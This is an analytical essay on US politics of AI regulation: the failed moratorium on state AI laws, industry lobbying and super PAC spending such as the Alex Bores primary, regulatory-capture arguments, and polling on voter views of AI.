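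Blackburn argued to the Senate that Congress had proved unable to legislate on emerging technology while states had acted, and named bills on online privacy and digital imitations that Congress had never passed. She left out the Take It Down Act, which Congress had passed that spring, but her general point was fair. She was open to preemption. In her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she said that Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed federal laws of its own, including ones that would override state law. Cantwell also hoped that the vote would allow work on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

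The vote is better evidence that AI was not yet a normal party issue. Most recorded votes that night divided the parties. The next one, on tax credits for wind and solar power, failed 47 to 53, and every senator voted with their party. The Senate would be very unlikely to remove a Republican energy provision by 99 to 1, even after its author had given up on it.

Cruz also used party cues to defend the moratorium. He told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "terrific", and he listed the moratorium's opponents as China, the Democratic governor of California, a teachers' union leader and "radical leftwing groups", among others, but didn't mention the Republican governors who opposed it. He was inviting Republicans to judge a proposal by who disliked it, which the messenger test is meant to prevent. The moratorium still failed, but that doesn't prove that Republicans were thinking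 for themselves, because the president and Republican governors had sent opposite signals and a senator could follow party cues and vote either way.

Democrats' unanimity is no better as evidence of what they believed about AI. They opposed the entire budget bill, so they had a strong reason to join Republicans in removing part of it. Their party controlled neither chamber nor the presidency, so state laws were also the only AI rules they had much chance of getting. Democrats who defend the states' right to regulate AI while Republicans control Congress may change their view if their own party takes control.

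### The defence bill and the executive order

Greene did not have to carry out her threat. The Senate passed the budget bill, without the moratorium, by 51 to 50, the House agreed by 218 to 214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, judged that the collapse of Republican support for the moratorium could deter members of Congress from reviving it soon.

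The deterrent lasted only until late that year, when the White House pushed to add a pause on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress must pass. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported the attempt, and Cruz had wanted a moratorium for most of the year, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025). Hawley and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, opposed it. PYMNTS reported that two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, also opposed it.

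Negotiators left the pause out of the text released on 7 December. Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it and that he was still looking for other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*. Leaders dropped the pause before any vote, so no member had to go on the record, and there is no count to compare with the 99 to 1 vote.

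Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that made it federal policy to have a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. The order told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against state AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart “Onerous” AI State Regulation* points out that the order lacks the force of law and has no effect until agencies carry it out.

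Before Trump signed the order, Roll Call reported that the plan would limit states' access to part of the $42.5 billion broadband programme based on their AI laws. Worry about this money had helped defeat the moratorium in July, when Cruz was assuring colleagues that the money was safe.

Florida and Utah show how poorly party predicted a Republican's position on preemption. DeSantis and Cox were defending Republican state governments against a Republican White House, so they were not protecting laws that Democrats had written. Like the governors who signed Sanders's letter, they had powers to protect and may also have worried about AI, and their opposition alone can't show which mattered more. The AI laws each of them signed or vetoed would be better evidence, because a governor who only cared about keeping the power to regulate would not need to use it.

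Congressional aides were not united behind the president either. In the survey publicised in February 2026, most Republican aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) reports that, by March, Congress had considered preemption twice in a year without enacting it.

Unlike the two earlier attempts, the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released that June offered national safety rules in return for preemption. A member's view of that exchange depends partly on whether they think the federal rules are strong enough for the danger, so it is better evidence of how they judge AI risk than their view of the moratorium was.

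## Industry money and lobbying

The moratorium on state AI laws set technology companies that wanted one national rule against a music industry that wanted to keep Tennessee's protection for singers. An industry can win allies in Congress by donating to gain access to legislators, by supplying information and helping to draft bills, or by rewarding and punishing candidates at elections. Information may change what a legislator believes about a risk, while donations and threats are more likely to change how the legislator acts on it.

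### Getting a meeting

The best evidence that money buys access is an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members from the district. Everyone due to attend had donated to campaigns, but the researchers randomly chose whether each request described them as donors or only as constituents.

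| Who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including other senior staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |

The requests were otherwise the same, so the mention of donations caused the gap, although the percentages represent only a handful of meetings. Offices were choosing whom to hear based partly on donations, which have no bearing on whether a person is right. The experiment doesn't show what effect the meetings had. It also involved ordinary donors, whereas a large company with its own lobbyists may get a meeting without donating.

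Some gifts from the AI industry look like attempts to buy access. Citation Needed's *Elections*, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, shows that donors linked to the industry gave about $109,000 to Speaker Mike Johnson's campaign and about $104,000 to the campaign of Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Both men held safe seats, so the money was probably not meant to decide who won. But the totals combine many donors, and different people may have given to each man for different reasons.

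### Help with the work

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, explains this by treating lobbying as help for allies rather than an attempt to change minds. Legislators care about more issues than they have time and staff for. When a lobbyist brings research, draft text and a count of likely votes, one of those issues takes less work, so the legislator does more on it and less on something else.

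Suppose a senator wants to pass a bill on testing frontier models and another on farm credit, but has only one aide free to work on them. If a company or advocacy group gives the aide a finished draft of the model-testing bill, that bill moves first, even though the senator's opinion of AI hasn't changed.

AI companies and their investors openly offer lawmakers help with drafting legislation. Soon after President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a nine-part proposal for a federal law, according to *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). Members of Congress who wanted a light national framework could start from that proposal.

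Help of this kind should matter most to legislators with little staff or time of their own. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators relied more on model bills from a conservative, business-backed network if they had less staff and time, or if they were conservative. Many state legislators who vote on AI work part-time with few aides.

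Lobbyists can also mislead without lying. If five sound studies find a proposed rule expensive and five find it cheap, a company's lobbyist can give a legislator only the five that find it expensive. A legislator who forgets how the lobbyist chose the studies will end up with a distorted belief. The remedy is to ask someone on the other side for studies too.

### Do contributions change votes?

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder doubted that companies buy votes, because campaign contributions are tiny compared with the federal spending that votes control (*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, 2003). If votes were for sale at those prices, companies should have bought far more of them. The researchers reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect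 or seemed to move votes against what the donors wanted. Party, ideology and constituents explained votes much better.

Others drew a different conclusion from much the same research. Thomas Stratmann pooled about 40 studies in a 2005 review and concluded that money does affect votes. Pooling can reveal an effect even if most of the studies found none, because a small study can easily miss a small effect. In a meta-analysis published the same year, Douglas Roscoe and Shannon Jenkins estimated that contributions affected about a third of the votes researchers had examined.

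All this work has trouble showing whether donations influence politicians, since donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch avoided the problem in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020) by studying very close elections, where luck partly decides the winner. If politicians repay donors, a company's shares should do better when a candidate it funded barely wins than when one barely loses, but they found no sign of this.

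Money may affect what members of Congress do before a vote more than how they vote. In *Buying Time* (1990), Richard Hall and Frank Wayman studied three House committees and found that contributions were associated with more work on a bill, such as offering amendments and negotiating behind the scenes, among members who were already sympathetic. This work would not show up in a study of votes alone.

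### What AI companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. OpenAI's spending nearly doubled from a year earlier and Anthropic's nearly tripled, which implies that each spent roughly $1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, close to their usual amounts.

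Anthropic spent more on lobbying than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six months.

These are small sums by Washington's standards. Organisations reported $5.33 billion of federal lobbying in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept spending at their early 2026 pace for a full year, their combined total would be about 0.2% of that.

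The filings also don't show how much a company spent on each subject. Meta lobbies on children's safety and privacy as well as AI, so much of its total may have nothing to do with frontier models. Companies also lobby harder when they expect new rules, so if more AI bills appear in a year of heavy lobbying, the bills may have caused the lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a jump in spending in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties.

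### Who pays for the AI super PACs

Election spending is larger. By September 2026, AI companies and a few rich individuals had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

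The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, want different laws. Investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes blocking state laws unless those safeguards are in place. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The figures in the table come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The Public First figures date from before the general election, so its final total may be higher.

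| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($20 million to the parent nonprofit), Anthropic employees ($3.2 million) |
| Congressional races | 50 | 14 |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
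| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | $0 |
| Total | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |

One race accounts for much of the difference between the networks. Leading the Future spent all $8.2 million of its opposition money against Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York, and Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. Outside that race, Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, spent $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats, probably because it already had many Democratic allies and would need Republican votes.

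It is hard to say how much of Public First's election money came from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit, Public First Action, from spending its gifts on elections. This condition has limited effect, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money to pay other expenses and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action said by the end of June that it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), and it doesn't have to name its donors.

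Meta concentrated on the states, setting aside $45 million for a bipartisan committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, to fight state AI bills that it considered burdensome, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Axios also reports that Meta set aside $65 million for two more committees, Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, though this sum may overlap with the $45 million. Actual spending was lower than these amounts. By August, AI companies had spent more than $20 million on state races, most of it from Meta and Google, according to an advocacy group's count reported in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

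Most of the advertisements don't mention AI, so few voters would have learned any of this from them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes two from Leading the Future's network. One praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. The other called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". The network's donors were using party cues to elect people who might agree with them about AI, and voters who responded to those cues were not expressing a view of AI.

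### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores, a state assemblyman, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, and ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him by February, when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

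By the vote on 23 June, Bores's supporters in the AI world had spent $19 million and his opponents $8 million, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The $19 million includes spending by groups outside the Public First network. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote.

Lasher was the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. His win therefore does not show that Leading the Future beat Bores, or that Public First wasted its money. Lasher could have won whether AI money had no effect or the two sides' spending had large effects that cancelled out.

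Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he told the companies on election night. Leading the Future spent over $8 million, but Lasher will probably still vote for regulation.

Its donors may also have wanted to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a warning to politicians that they will become targets if they lead a push for AI rules without the industry. Public First, by contrast, was signaling that it would defend them. Before the vote, Bores made a similar point in The Nation's *Alex Bores*, arguing that other politicians would learn from the result whether anyone could restrain AI.

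The result gives legislators little reason to fear Leading the Future. It attacked only one congressional candidate in the country, and he lost to someone with similar views. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race the same month after months of criticising AI money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But politicians remember the $8 million more easily than the reasons it may not have mattered. If the threat of such spending does influence them, it does so without giving them any reason to think AI is safer.

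### Did the money win elections in November?

Super PACs often publish their win rates, which depend mostly on which races they choose. The clearest example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on. A spokesman claimed that Fairshake had backed winners in about 92% of its races. White (2026) separated the safe races from the rest in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

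| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

A committee with no influence on any election would expect to win 83 of 92 races, or 90%, if it backed the same 74 favourites as Fairshake and tossed a coin in the other 18 races. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, and its record was one race better, at 84 of 92.

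AI super PACs followed a similar plan in the general election. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on Bores. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

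Its largest expenditure in a competitive general election was about $5 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, though most of that money came from cryptocurrency.

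*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026, in *TIME*) credited anger over data centres with shaping some of the key races. That may be true of South Carolina. But Democrats won both chambers, so Republicans in close races were losing with and without AI money. Their losses are therefore weak evidence that the money backfired, just as wins in safe seats are weak evidence that it worked.

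Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left when the campaign ended, and members of the new Congress who are thinking about the 2028 election will know that.

### Are safety warnings a bid for advantage?

Anthropic sells frontier models, warns that they are dangerous, and funds a group that wants to regulate them. In September 2026, several Republicans dismissed company warnings as self-interested, repeating an argument that economists have made for decades. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

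In AI, the danger is that the fixed costs of regulation would burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a law requires safety audits that cost any developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company could lobby for such a law, sincerely believe in it, and still gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

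Molly White says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic's own explanation, which is compatible with White's, is that groups opposed to regulation had large resources and it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026).

The best reply to the capture argument is that a law covering only developers of the largest models costs a start-up nothing until it becomes large, so most of the burden falls on Anthropic and its biggest rivals. Such a law could still protect them if it discouraged smaller companies from growing past the threshold. Legislators can test this by checking where the threshold is set and asking small developers whether they object.

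Anthropic gave tentative support to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI, only after legislators had amended it. Anthropic may have asked for changes to fix real defects or to remove the parts that would cost it most. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill. Anthropic later supported other AI laws in the state, and Kovacevich believes its opponents created Leading the Future in response.

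Andreessen and Horowitz, on the other side, have invested heavily in AI and would profit from light regulation, so their reassurances warrant as much skepticism as Anthropic's warnings.

Companies that fear AI also lobby. Idaho's bail industry and Tennessee's music industry wanted legal limits on AI, and neither was mainly worried about catastrophe.

### Beliefs or bills

Nobody has measured the views of members of Congress on AI before and after a donation or a lobbyist's visit. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NOTUS that the AI industry's election money "obviously affects" members. NOTUS suggests that fundraising was one reason Democratic offices disliked the label "critical of AI". If so, money changed what those offices would say in public, but perhaps not how worried the members were.

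Leading the Future's main aim is a federal law that overrides state laws. Judged by the text of bills, the group has so far failed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress had released three serious bills on frontier models by early December 2026, and that none of them would override stronger state laws.

The industry's opponents have not succeeded at making law either, since Congress has passed no binding rules on catastrophic risk. An industry that wants no new rules has the easier task, because it needs only a committee chair who never schedules the bill. No member then has to explain a vote, so this is where industry influence would be hardest to see. It would also be hardest to prove, because Trump's veto, the 60-vote rule in the Senate and disagreement among Democrats would each have slowed these bills without any lobbying.

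Public First's Republican arm spent about $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. In December she became the only Republican behind the draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills. Anyone who assumes that Leading the Future's money explains why a member opposes regulation should also suspect that Public First's money explains Maloy's support for it. But it is at least as likely that each network backed people who already leaned its way. What Maloy said about AI before Public First backed her would be better evidence of her motives than the money.

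It is unknown whether money affects one party more. Kalla and Broockman's experiment was not designed to compare the parties, and the spending totals show only where donors thought their money would be useful. But there is reason to expect industry to influence the parties in different ways. In the survey of state legislators, Republicans thought it more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies, so information from industry may influence them more. Election threats have so far been aimed at Democrats. Democrats who want strict AI rules have seen Leading the Future spend $8.2 million against Bores, while no Republican in Congress has faced an attack from that network. Republicans who want such rules have instead faced pressure from their own party. Before Fiefia won in Utah, the White House pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill.

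## What voters think, and whether legislators know it

Politicians want campaign money because it helps them win votes, so voters' opinions should matter to them at least as much. Most Republican voters, like most Democratic voters, want stricter rules on AI. Voters' opinions therefore explain the positions of Democrats in Congress better than those of Republicans.

### How worried voters are, and what they want done

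The table covers four pollsters. The Pew Research Center figures come from Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, which uses surveys of 5,023 adults in June 2025 and 3,605 in March 2025. AP-NORC, run by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults, according to Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The Economist/YouGov figures are from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Reuters/Ipsos figures cover registered voters and come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). None of the named sponsors is an AI company or advocacy group.

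| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI's risks are very serious | Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
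| Government should limit data-centre construction | Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October 2026 | 69% | 43% | 26 points |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | −18 points |

Pew found almost no gap in concern between the parties, but its survey is 15 months older than the others and its question was broader. Someone tired of customer-service chatbots could say they were more concerned than excited about AI without thinking it is dangerous. Pew also counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Reuters/Ipsos and YouGov reported independents separately, which tends to widen the gap because the people left in each party are more partisan.

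Many more Republicans want stricter regulation (61%) than think the risks are very serious (29%). If the two polls are comparable, at least 32% of Republicans want stricter rules for a risk they don't consider very serious. That can be rational if they expect the rules to have few downsides. A legislator therefore can't infer how much voters fear AI from how many want to regulate it.

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say so. They differed more on older disputes. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

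More people worry about misuse of AI than about loss of control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of adults worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Still, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

### Falling behind China

Whether voters would accept losing ground to China depends heavily on how pollsters describe the choice. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. By 73% to 23%, they thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. A Politico poll published four days earlier found people split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though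 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise the American lead.

The polls described different choices, so these results don't necessarily show a framing effect. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to rank two goals, and almost nobody is against developing AI responsibly. Politico asked about giving something up for safety.

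Still, clearly stating a downside of rules doesn't always reduce support for them. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter regulation that might give China the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still preferred the stricter rules, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Swartz works for the firm, which named no outside sponsor, and his summary doesn't give exact percentages.

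Most Americans want both AI safety and a lead over China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China and 81% put safety before innovation. A Republican legislator who opposes a slowdown because of China therefore probably represents many of his own voters. He would have more trouble claiming their support for opposing every rule, since most rules would reduce the lead much less than a slowdown would.

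### Which party voters trust

Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll released on 15 September found that 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026) notes in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led.

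In the AP-NORC poll two weeks later, 21% trusted Republicans more, 23% trusted Democrats more, and 39% trusted neither. Many who picked a party in the Times/Siena poll probably had only a slight preference, since it is unlikely that so many people lost faith in both parties so quickly. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) had found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### Does support for AI depend on who holds power?

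Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, according to Anderson and Bishop. By June 2025, Republican concern had fallen by nine points and Democratic concern had risen by five.

Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, tracked opinion daily. Since April 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 Americans a day from a paid online panel and asked how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. From December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, average support among Republicans was higher than among Democrats.

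Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power. This would also fit Pew's results, since Republicans were more worried than Democrats under President Biden. But Jones's survey covered only one change of power, and other things happened around the same time. Jones points out that Republicans may have liked AI's growing commercial use and Democrats may have disliked its association with Elon Musk.

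The date of the crossover is also uncertain. Eleven people a day is about 330 a month, so if a third were Republicans, each monthly Republican average would be based on about 110 people. Jones's statistical test shows that support changed at different rates in the two parties over the whole period, but it doesn't show a sudden change at the election. Gallup (2026) found that between 2025 and 2026, while Republicans held power, trust on AI fell from 41% to 35% among Republicans, a larger drop than in any other political group.

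Even if the hypothesis is right, voters may still be rational. A Republican who thinks Trump's officials will handle AI more competently than Biden's did should expect less harm from the same technology. A Republican who relaxed only because Trump praised AI would be following a party cue, but would give Jones the same answer. Jones plans to continue until at least June 2027. By then Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, will have controlled Congress for several months, but this will test the hypothesis only weakly because Trump will still be president.

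### Before and after the "hoax" post

Trump called AI danger a hoax in a post on 14 September 2026. If Republican voters followed him, fewer of them should have thought afterwards that AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) asked about this in May and again in July. AP-NORC ran its poll between the post and the White House's accord with AI companies on 29 September, so it was well timed to detect an effect.

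| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Democrats: too fast | Republicans: too fast | Gap | All adults giving no view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 points | 0% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 68% | 56% | 12 points | 11% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 points | 1% |

Measured worry among Republicans fell sharply between May and July, before the post, but probably only because some people gave no view in July. About 11% of people gave none that month, whereas everyone gave one in May. Among adults with an opinion, 71% said "too fast" in both May and July. Measured worry among Republicans barely changed after July.

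If Republicans were as likely as everyone else to give no view, the same adjustment would put them at about 63% in July, making the fall to 54% in September nine points. A drop of roughly that size could mean that some Republicans followed the president, but it could also come from the change of pollster and panel. Democrats hardly changed after the same adjustment, which makes the second explanation somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out.

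YouGov's longer comparison suggests that opinion has moved more on the Democrats' side of the spectrum. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Three years of rapid progress in AI apparently neither reassured conservatives as a group nor alarmed them further.

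The post did not persuade most Republicans that AI needs no new rules. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that began the day after the accord, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, and a third thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. The accord had already softened the president's message, so some Republicans may have felt freer to express these views.

A better test would compare answers to identical questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes surveys of about 1,300 adults in February–March and again in June–July, with results by party. Repeating those questions after September would remove the differences between pollsters, but it could not separate the effect of Trump's post from that of the warnings he was answering.

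### What politicians think their voters want

Legislators can follow voters only if they know what voters want, and many don't. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state-level politicians to estimate their constituents' support for policies on nine issues, then compared the answers with estimates based on large opinion surveys. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than the surveys indicated, and Republicans overestimated by more. This difference remained between Republicans and Democrats from the same district, so it can't be because Republicans represent more conservative places.

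One likely reason is that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group. Republican citizens were particularly likely to contact legislators, especially Republican legislators. A legislator who treats the people who contact him as representative of the district will misjudge its opinion, even if he reads every letter fairly.

Congressional staff make similar mistakes. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that staff misjudged constituents' views on issues such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. This is a correlation, and staff with skewed perceptions may have sought out those groups. Staff also tended to assume that constituents shared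 their views.

Later studies have confirmed that officials misjudge the public, but not always in the same direction. Jean-Benoit Pilet, Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that most overestimated how conservative voters were. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira (2024) found that unelected Americans such as lobbyists and civil servants were about as inaccurate, but erred towards their own opinions rather than consistently to the right.

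None of these studies asked about AI, but they suggest that a legislator who thinks the danger of AI is overstated will also overestimate how many voters agree with him. Lobbying could make this worse, particularly if Republicans in Congress, like those in state legislatures, give companies' views more weight than Democrats do. But people who object to a data centre often turn up at public meetings, so legislators may understand voters' anger about electricity bills better than their worries about losing control of AI.

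Legislators who guess that support for a policy is lower than polls suggest may be predicting how much would remain after a campaign against it. Polls on background checks for gun buyers typically find overwhelming support, yet when Maine held a referendum on them in 2016, about 52% voted no. Opponents had campaigned, and voters were deciding on a particular law rather than an appealing idea. Support for "stricter regulation" of AI could shrink similarly once voters hear the drawbacks of a specific bill.

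Sending legislators better polls may not help much. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 American legislators data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards. In an earlier experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011), however, New Mexico legislators who received poll results from their districts on a spending proposal were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. That poll concerned a vote the legislators were about to cast, which may be why they used it.

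### How many votes depend on AI?

A legislator can know that voters want AI rules and still ignore that preference if few will vote on it. In Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country. In its *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% did, and 4% put AI first or second, compared with 45% for the cost of living.

Suppose 250,000 people vote in a House district and 2% of them, or 5,000, care most about AI. If half would never have voted for the incumbent and half of the rest like his position, he has at most 1,250 votes to lose. If all of them switched to his opponent, his margin would shrink by 2,500 votes, or one percentage point, which would matter only in a very close race.

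However, both of Puck's surveys came before the September warnings, and a voter can worry about AI without calling it the "biggest issue". A voter who names the cost of living may be thinking of a power bill that she blames on data centres. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that sensible legislators also consider opinions that voters don't yet hold strongly, because a future opponent could stir those opinions up. A member who votes against safety testing loses little now but could lose his seat if a serious AI accident happens before the next election.

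Republicans in Congress appear to be much further from their voters on AI than Democrats are. NOTUS classified fewer than 15% of Republican members as critical of AI, while 54% of Republican adults think it is developing too fast. These figures measure different things, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Republican members who resist all new rules are not following the majority of their voters.

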